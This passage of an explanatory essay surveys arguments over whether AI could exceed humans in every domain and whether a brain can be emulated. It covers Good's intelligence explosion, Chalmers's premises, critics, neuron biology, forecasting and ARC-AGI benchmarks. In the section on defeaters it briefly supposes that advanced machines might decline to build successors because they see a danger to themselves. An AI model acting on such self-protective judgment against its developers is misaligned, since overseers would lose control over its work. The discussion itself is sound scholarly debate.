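# Whether AI Could Surpass Human Intelligence in Every Domain, and Whether a Brain Can Be Simulated Exactly

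## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a text or proving a theorem. Computers already outperform people at many of these tasks. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether computers could outperform people at all of them. They also disagree about whether a computer could simulate a human brain exactly, and whether a machine would need such a simulation to surpass human intelligence.

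### Three separate claims

People discussing this subject often confuse three claims: that machines exceed people at some tasks, that machines could exceed people at every task, and that engineers could copy a human brain in a computer. Evidence for one of these claims usually doesn't settle another, though people present it as if it did.

Machines already outperform people at some tasks. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and how AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the world's best players between 2015 and 2017. Neither program could play the other's game. If progress had stopped there, machines would have been superhuman at two board games, but most of human thought would have been beyond them and no brain would have been copied.

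The claim that AI could surpass humans at every task is about what could exist, so it was as true or false in 1900 as it is now. It also doesn't require copying a brain. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and they work very differently from brain tissue. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons, who works on copying brains, still thinks these models may reach human-scale intelligence.

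Copying a brain would not by itself make a machine surpass human intelligence. A perfect copy of an average adult's brain would have that adult's abilities, so if the adult played chess badly, the copy would too. On slow hardware, the copy would do worse than the original at any timed task. On much faster hardware, it would think faster than the original, so copying could help a machine surpass humans if such hardware were available. But even if every attempt to copy a brain failed, some other design might still work.

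### Narrow, general and superhuman

A *narrow system* is one built or tested for one kind of task, such as chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. *General intelligence* is the ability to perform well, and to learn to perform well, across most tasks the human mind can do. Learning matters because it lets a person pick up an unfamiliar card game in an evening, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would have needed new programming to play draughts.

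This definition uses the range of human abilities as its standard, and that range leaves out a great deal. Almost nobody, for example, can multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their head. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a statistical pattern in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated generality largely without reference to that older work.

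The psychologists' pattern helps explain why people easily misread a machine's success at a narrow task. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow the plot of a film and plan a day of errands, so the exam is decent evidence of that person's other abilities. The same inference can fail badly for a machine, which may be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*.

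*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, and definitions of it now differ. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines it as AI that matches a well-educated adult in breadth and depth of skill.

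In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. This is a more demanding standard than AGI, because a machine could meet either definition of AGI and still be worse than the best human mathematician or comic novelist. Asking whether machines could surpass people at everything is close to asking whether superintelligence is possible.

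### Which people the machine has to beat

The claim that a machine is "better than people" is vague without a *human baseline*, the person or group the machine has to outperform. The baseline may be average adults, trained experts or the best person alive.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares how well language models and people assign probabilities to future events. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to an event that then happened scores 0.04 on that question. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores 0.

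The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best language model in its sample in October 2025, with a score of 0.101 (lower is better). GPT-4.5 did better than the median forecast from the general public, which had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year. It did worse than the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who scored 0.081. Whether the model surpassed humans on this test therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

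By July 2026 the institute was reporting, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best AI systems had probably closed the gap. But the superforecasters in that comparison had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their score to newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects the superforecasters' objections. They object that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial prices, where access to data may matter more than judgment. They also object that several AI systems enter every two weeks, which gives one of them a fair chance of beating the superforecasters' score by luck. A human baseline can therefore be out of date or badly matched to the test, as well as too low.

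### Neurons and the size of the human brain

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain. Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* describes each neuron as having a cell body, fine branches (dendrites) that receive signals, and a longer fibre (the axon) that sends them on.

Signals reach a neuron's dendrites as chemicals called neurotransmitters. These act on receptors in the cell's surface and open channels that let electrically charged atoms through, which changes the voltage inside the cell. Some inputs push the voltage towards firing and others away from it. The neuron in effect adds them up, both across its branches and over short stretches of time. If the total crosses a threshold, a brief electrical pulse called a *spike* travels down the axon; otherwise, none does. At the far end of the axon, the spike releases neurotransmitter at a *synapse*, the junction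 through which one neuron affects another, and the process begins again in the next cell. Other chemicals, called *neuromodulators*, change how whole groups of neurons respond; dopamine is the best known.

Learning alters this machinery. When one neuron signals to another frequently, it may release more neurotransmitter with each spike, an effect that lasts from tens of milliseconds to a few minutes. In longer-lasting changes, the receiving cell adds receptors and the synapse grows larger and more effective. Synapses can also weaken, new ones can form, and the brain prunes branches it no longer needs. A brain's wiring therefore reflects its past, and a copy that could not change in the same ways would soon stop resembling a living original.

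The human brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms and contains about 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron.

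The popular figure of 86 billion neurons is reliable only to its order of magnitude. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. With so small a sample, the study can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other count he could find covered five elderly women and gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference.

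The brain runs on about 20 watts, the figure used in Wang's *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (2026). *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives a lower figure, 12 watts, and compares it with the 21 million watts used by Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer. On either figure, Frontier drew at least a million times as much power as a brain.

### Simulation, emulation and the meanings of "exact"

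Many people use "simulation" and "emulation" as synonyms, but Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them, following a convention that Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg set out in 2008. A *brain simulation* matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its inner workings may differ from the brain's. A *brain emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal processes at a stated level of detail.

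A language model trained on one person's diary may learn to imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer, because it has only the patterns in the text to go on. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain whatever physical trace the event had left, and would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not remove this difference, because the diary holds far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the brain that wrote it, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

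Emulation in this sense refers to the kind of model, not how accurate it is. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, meaning how closely a model's predictions match the living brain, as a separate quantity, so an emulation can be inaccurate. Its builders must also choose how much detail to include. They may start from a *connectome*, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, and represent each neuron as a *point neuron*, a simplified model cell that has no shape and just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Or they may model finer detail, down towards individual molecules. Finer detail requires more computing, which engineers count in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations on a computer, and *FLOP/s*, the number of them done per second.

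An "exact" copy of a brain could mean at least three different things.

**The same behaviour** means that the copy speaks and acts as the person would. Taken strictly, this requires more than matching the person's recorded behaviour, because it includes situations that nobody has yet observed. The diary model fails in those situations.

A copy has **the same causal workings** as a brain if each part affects the other parts as its counterpart does in the brain, down to the chosen level of detail, and if learning changes the copy in the same way. This is hard to confirm from the outside because different settings of neurons and synapses can produce much the same overall activity, so a model may match the recordings even if it works differently from the brain.

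An exact simulation could mean one that reproduces the brain's **moment-by-moment activity**, with every spike occurring when it occurs in the original. This requires the right workings, the right starting state for every cell, and the right inputs afterwards. A tiny error in one neuron's voltage can change whether that neuron crosses its firing threshold, and the extra or missing spike then disturbs the neurons it connects to. A copy with the right workings could therefore fall out of step with the original almost at once, yet still have the same memories and much the same character. A proof that nobody can match a brain spike for spike would not rule out reproducing how it works.

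### The main views

People who think machines could surpass humans in every domain often start with the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that because the brain is a mechanical system that blind evolution produced, engineers should be able to build its equal and then improve on it. Those who reject this in principle hold that some part of human thought is beyond any computer.

A more common doubt is that general ability is too hard to achieve, either because narrow skills do not add up to it, however many machines acquire, or because it would take too many resources. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* rejects the claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle, but holds that with present chip technology it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. At the other extreme, some people think the question is already partly settled. Deni Ellis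 Béchard's Scientific American essay opens with a friend who maintains that AI already has humanlike intelligence and that an observer from 1995 would agree. The friend thinks people raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

Opinion on copying the brain divides over a different question, which is how much biological detail a copy would need. Zanichelli and colleagues regard a faithful emulation as a goal for engineering and experiment, but nobody yet knows which details it would require. If neurons and their connections are enough, the task is enormous but can be specified. If the copy also needs hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the movements of single molecules, it may be practically impossible. Whether that would hold machines back depends on whether intelligence needs a brain's design.

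## The case that machines can exceed people in every domain

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

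Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought that anyone who could build one could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure. He expected the machine to be a large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain would cost ten dollars a neuron, or a hundred billion dollars in total, but his argument didn't depend on anyone building such a simulation.

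Good's definition already describes a machine that exceeds people at everything, and the intelligence explosion starts only once that machine exists. The explosion therefore can't be evidence that such a machine is possible.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to fill the gap. He reserves the term "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

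1. AI will exist one day.
2. AI, once it exists, will lead to AI+.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war that stops the research. Chalmers laid out the argument this way so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Chalmers's definitions require a scale of intelligence on which a mouse, a person and a machine can all be placed. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly denies that such a scale exists. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

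Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no fact makes one overall score for general intelligence the correct one. To produce such a score, someone has to list the kinds of task that matter, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. One sensible set of weights might give a machine a score of 3.56, and another equally sensible set would give a very different score.

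One reply is that ordinary concepts work this way too. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* uses the example of strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than the author's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting free weights, using a weight machine and most similar tasks, and this doesn't require strength to have a single essence. The reply justifies using the word "intelligence", but it depends on abilities going together, which they do much less reliably in machines than in people.

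The claim about every domain has a better defence because it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. A machine that beat the best person at every task would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. The dispute is then about whether one machine could do that. Kelly thinks not, because engineers always face trade-offs. Kelly's example is industrial machines, which as a class outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* answers that the trade-offs in evolved brains need not limit machines. A brain has to fit its skills into one skull, whereas a data centre can run a chess program and a translation program side by side and send each problem to the right one. Adding skills this way takes more hardware and electricity, but it needn't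 make the existing skills worse.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel still expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains. That is reasonable for the systems people are likely to build, but it doesn't rule out a machine that people can't outperform in any domain.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, went further in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that "all possible problems" includes a vast number with no pattern, unlike the real world.

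Yudkowsky illustrates generality with predictors of a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a 73 percent chance. Another uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about two thirds. If the true chance of heads is 73 percent, the fixed predictor is right from the start, and the estimate from Laplace's rule gets close within a couple of hundred throws. If the true chance is 7 percent, the fixed predictor stays wrong, while the estimate from Laplace's rule approaches 7 percent. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. None of these predictors can beat chance on a truly random sequence, but some methods succeed across a much wider range of realistic problems than others,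 and the case for superhuman machines requires only this sense of "general".

Chalmers also offers a version of his argument that doesn't rely on a single measure of intelligence. It requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better programmers, and other abilities that rise along with it. The second condition is demanding if the claim covers every domain, because the link has to hold for each ability separately. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy. He adds that the self-improving machine needn't have an ability itself if it can build another machine that does.

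### Why a human-level machine should be possible

Chalmers's main support for his first premise is the *emulation argument*. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey physical laws, that people will be able to emulate this machine, and that an emulation would behave intelligently, so there will be AI. The second step relies on the claim that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate anything made of them. The emulation only has to follow the brain's inner processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so its individual neural spikes could diverge from the original's.

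Critics have attacked each step. Some, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that human thought can do things no computer can. Chalmers answers that the brain would still be a physical system, and that engineers might build a device that uses the same physics. The philosopher John Searle holds that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by judging intelligence from behaviour alone. That seems right here, because a machine that wrote better proofs than any mathematician would have surpassed mathematicians at writing proofs, whether or not it understood them. The objection he takes most seriously is that something nonphysical helps drive human behaviour. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't rule it out.

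His second argument, the *evolutionary argument*, doesn't involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that a selection effect weakens this argument. Intelligent life might be so improbable that it arises on very few planets, but anyone wondering about it would still live on one of them. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to produce. Octopuses provide some evidence for the argument, since they evolved considerable intelligence on a separate branch from humans. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on the emulation argument.

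In his essay, Chollet raises a different objection, that human intelligence depends on a body and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language, and Chollet doubts that a human brain could learn to run an octopus's body. He expects a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve little more than a clever person does today. If brainpower alone were decisive, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional control over the world.

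Chalmers replies that if bodies and culture matter, engineers can supply them, either by giving the machine a robot body and others to interact with or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. That would take more computing, but it wouldn't change the argument. Language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so unlike a child raised in the wild, they don't start without a culture. Yudkowsky observes that exceptional people have nearly the same brain as everyone else. The differences among people are therefore weak evidence about a mind with a hundred times the capacity, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is a poor guide to what humans can do.

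Yudkowsky's best evidence that a machine can do without inherited culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, while medicine has no equivalent. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone produces progress "thinkism", and points out that nobody can work out how cells age just by thinking. A superhuman biologist would still have to wait for experiments, but it could choose better ones and learn more from each, which is enough to outdo human biologists.

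### From human level to above it

Chalmers's second premise depends on an *extendible* method, his term for one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because having more children doesn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation has much the same problem, since even a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because if one training method reached human level, engineers could improve it or train the system further.

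A copied brain could still help indirectly. Researchers could run it faster, alter it, or study it to find out how intelligence works. But each of those adds something to the copying. The steps of the argument therefore differ in how much they need from brain emulation:

| Step | Must a brain copy be possible in principle? | Must people achieve one in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is possible (emulation argument) | Yes | No |
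| Human-level AI will exist (emulation argument) | Yes | Yes |
| Human-level AI will exist (evolutionary argument) | No | No |
| AI leads to AI+ | No | No |
| AI+ leads to AI++ | No | No |

One objection to the second premise is that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Another is that human designers can match their own intelligence but not exceed it. Chalmers finds both unlikely, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had stopped right at the limit.

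### What faster hardware would and wouldn't give

In a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom argued on physical grounds that the limit is much higher for machines than for brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres per second, while light can carry them between processors at up to 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times as fast. Computers can also be as large as a warehouse because they don't have to fit inside a skull.

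Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be while still working as one unit. Suppose a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal covers at most 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so a biological brain could be a ball up to 60 centimetres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. The human brain takes up little more than a litre, so it could grow about eighty-fold before reaching this limit. The size of the skull and the energy that brain tissue uses are tighter constraints. Bostrom puts the limit for an electronic system at about 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, roughly a ball 1,000 kilometres across.

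Computers' advantage in clock rate is much less impressive given the brain's parallelism. In 1965, Good expected computers to gain a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once.

If every neuron fired 200 times a second, the brain's 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses would transmit between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 signals a second. A single processor that performs one operation per tick manages 2 × 10^9 operations a second. Even if one operation could do the work of one synaptic signal, the processor would be 10 million to 100 million times too slow to match the brain, although its clock ticks 10 million times faster than a neuron fires.

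This calculation overstates the brain's processing power, because most neurons fire far below their maximum rate most of the time. Good also noted that neurons are unreliable and that the brain must therefore duplicate some of its work, so a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations. Engineers can make up the remaining difference by running many processing units at once, as supercomputers do.

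Once a machine has enough parallel units, its clock rate becomes an advantage for long calculations in which each step depends on the one before. Bostrom estimates that the brain can complete no more than about a hundred such steps in a second. At that rate, a million steps would take nearly three hours, while a 2 GHz chip that completed one step per tick would finish in half a millisecond. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows for a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural firing. That reduces the machine's speed advantage from ten million times to 10,000 times, so it could still do a year's thinking in under an hour.

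That assumes somebody has written or trained the right program, which fast hardware doesn't supply. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. But he notes that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project would be far beyond people for most practical purposes.

The advantages of software depend less on such estimates. Training a human expert takes decades, but a computer can copy a trained program as quickly as any other file. Researchers could add neurons to one region of an emulated brain, see what changed, and go back to the saved version if the result was worse. Every hour, a billion copies of a program could also pool what they had learned, although Bostrom excludes the first brain emulations because their memories would have no common format.

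Adding more minds doesn't guarantee better thinking, however. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech, which copies of a program could avoid. But identical copies would make the same mistakes, so a million copies of a mediocre mathematician might never produce a great proof.

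### Whether each generation would improve on the last

The third premise is a stricter version of Good's intelligence explosion argument. Chalmers imagines a series of machines in which each designs the next, and each is more intelligent than its designer by at least a fixed amount. After enough steps, the series reaches AI++. The argument depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

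If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, each machine still improves on its designer, but the series never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Both series begin with the same 10 percent gain, so a first success at self-improvement wouldn't show which of them was under way.

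Chalmers thinks that small differences in design ability have large effects, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument for this. His example is Turing, whose work helped produce the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing comparable. The example is weak, because Turing built on the mathematics of his time, and Chollet would credit much of the result to the civilisation around him. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by suggesting that a superteacher could teach people to be still better teachers, who would teach better ones again, causing a "teaching explosion". No such explosion has happened, perhaps because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Machines that design other machines can change the learning system itself as well as its training, but that doesn't prove that they will keep making gains as large.

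Chollet expects returns to fall because other parts of the process become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky grants that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might speed up progress only fiftyfold. Even that figure is generous. If only their thinking sped up, a fiftyfold gain would require everything else, including running experiments, to have taken no more than about 2 percent of the original time. If everything else had taken 10 percent, progress could speed up at most tenfold. Yudkowsky answers that faster researchers would switch to smaller and quicker experiments.

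Diminishing returns are a much stronger objection to AI++ than to the claim that machines can exceed people in every domain. If a series of AI systems stopped improving at 21 percent above the best human in each ability, there would be no intelligence explosion, but the machines would still exceed people in every domain.

### What could prevent it, and what the argument proves

Chalmers defines a *defeater* as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may not want to build intelligent machines, or governments may forbid it. Advanced machines might also decline to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because they saw a danger to themselves. Chalmers thinks motivational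 defeaters are the most likely, though he doubts that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government wouldn't prevent the research, for fear that a foreign power would build the machines first.

A defeater in this sense doesn't refute the argument. If every country banned the research tomorrow, nobody would build a machine that exceeds people in every domain, but such a machine would still be possible. If the premises are true and the links between abilities hold, they support the claim that such a machine can exist and that people could eventually make one. Chalmers's timescale, "within centuries", is a separate estimate that he added to the premises. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning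 about what such a machine could do didn't depend on it.

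## The case that general ability is much harder than narrow skill

Like Good, many researchers expected general intelligence too soon. Computers mastered one narrow task after another, and each success made general intelligence seem closer than it was. The usual explanations concern how much work, data or feedback superhuman general ability would take, and therefore how much success at one task should raise expectations about the next. They don't imply that such ability is impossible.

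### Perception and movement

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers did well at things adults find hard, such as draughts and intelligence tests, and badly at things a small child does easily, such as recognising a face or crossing a room. In *Mind Children* (1988), he attributed this pattern, now called *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants, so the brain's machinery for it is highly refined. Abstract reasoning is so recent that evolution has had little time to improve it. The older machinery also works outside awareness, so seeing feels easy and people cannot tell a programmer how they do it.

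*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, uses the paradox to argue that people misjudge their own abilities. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only by comparison with other humans, since writing a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult. If this is right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate, and household chores may be among the most demanding things people do.

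Robots' results in homes fit this well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts their success rate at 12 percent on real household tasks, against 89.4 percent on RLBench, a set of object-handling tasks in a software simulation. A failed attempt in a simulation does little harm, and the software can reset the scene at once. In a real kitchen, drawers stick and people move things. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed testing whether a machine could make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it had never seen.

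Driving is the main counterexample, because it is almost entirely perception and movement. Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities by the end of 2025, and Stanford HAI describes the early safety records of driverless cars as promising. But roads have lanes and rules, companies have mostly run the cars where the weather is good, and people off-site can take over.

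Moravec's observation has held up better than his evolutionary explanation for it. Vision is extremely old, yet AI systems have matched the human baseline on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Clocks are too recent for evolution to have prepared people to read them, yet the best model in Stanford HAI's report read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time, against 90.1 percent for people. The number of examples a machine can learn from seems to matter more than the age of the skill. The web supplied millions of photographs but has no comparable record of how much force a hand should use on a stuck drawer. On this view, the main obstacle for home robots is a shortage of data, which companies can reduce, though recording physical work is slow and expensive.

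### How much experience learning takes

A learner that needs few examples is less affected by a shortage of them. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense, because developers can increase a system's skill with more training data. Suppose one person learns to solve a new kind of puzzle from three examples and another needs 10,000. If they started with the same knowledge and end up equally good at the puzzle, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. A narrow system can therefore be superhuman at its task and still have very little intelligence by this definition.

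Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 public contest. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of the next contest scored 91.25 percent.

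ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, uses small games instead. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. The system has to find out by experiment which shapes are objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge so a player can't succeed by having read a great deal.

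The score depends on how many actions the system needs on each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline is the median number of actions among those who finished the level. Human players have solved every game, though each player did not necessarily solve them all.

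| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard test | With the company's own memory software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | n/a |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | n/a |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | n/a |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The March figure comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, the July figure from Zeng and colleagues, and the December figures from Faisal. The earliest scores may not be strictly comparable with the rest. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize originally used the second-best human result as the baseline, but changed it because one lucky run could set the standard for a level.

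The jump is still enormous. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than machines, because a machine might solve a game only after far more trial and error. But with OpenAI's memory software, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The model wrote compact notes on each game, using a shorthand it made up for objects, rules and plans. It seems to have been learning the games, and from less experience than people needed.

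Those results also weaken an older objection. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* defends their view by arguing that people actively seek information, whereas language models passively predict the next word. That fairly describes the first stage of training, but a model that must experiment with an unfamiliar game to discover its rules is seeking information, and by late 2026 the best models did this efficiently.

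ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a system gains inside the game, however. The experience it had in training doesn't count against its score, and there the gap between models and people is vast. Suppose a child hears 20,000 words a day:

- In a year the child hears about 7.3 million words, and by the age of ten about 73 million.
- Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that language models read. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words.
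- 11 trillion divided by 73 million is roughly 150,000.

At 20,000 words a day, a child would need about 1.5 million years to hear as much. The gap remains very large if the daily figure is halved or doubled, which moves the ratio to about 300,000 or 75,000.

The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. A child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, which the word count omits, and starts with a brain already shaped by evolution. The model also knows far more about law, chemistry and foreign languages than a ten-year-old does. But few researchers think these differences fully explain the ratio. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

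Some researchers are testing how well a model can do with very little training data. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only about a thousand ARC puzzles and no text from the web. The model solved 44 percent of the first ARC-AGI test but only 7 percent of the second. By the end of 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That model is tiny by current standards; GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Models are getting better at learning from little data, but the near-perfect scores belong to systems built on models already trained on a large part of the internet.

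Inefficient learning becomes a serious obstacle when data is scarce and nobody can generate more, as with a rare disease or the habits of one office. If trillions of words about a subject exist, a system that learns inefficiently can still become an expert in it. Programs can also generate their own data where the rules are simple, as AlphaGo Zero did for Go.

### Learning after training ends

A new employee's brain changes during the first month on the job, as synapses strengthen, weaken and form. Most current language models don't change in a comparable way while people use them. Training sets their *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly their artificial neurons affect one another, and the weights then stay fixed. What a model picks up during a task exists only in its *context window*, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once.

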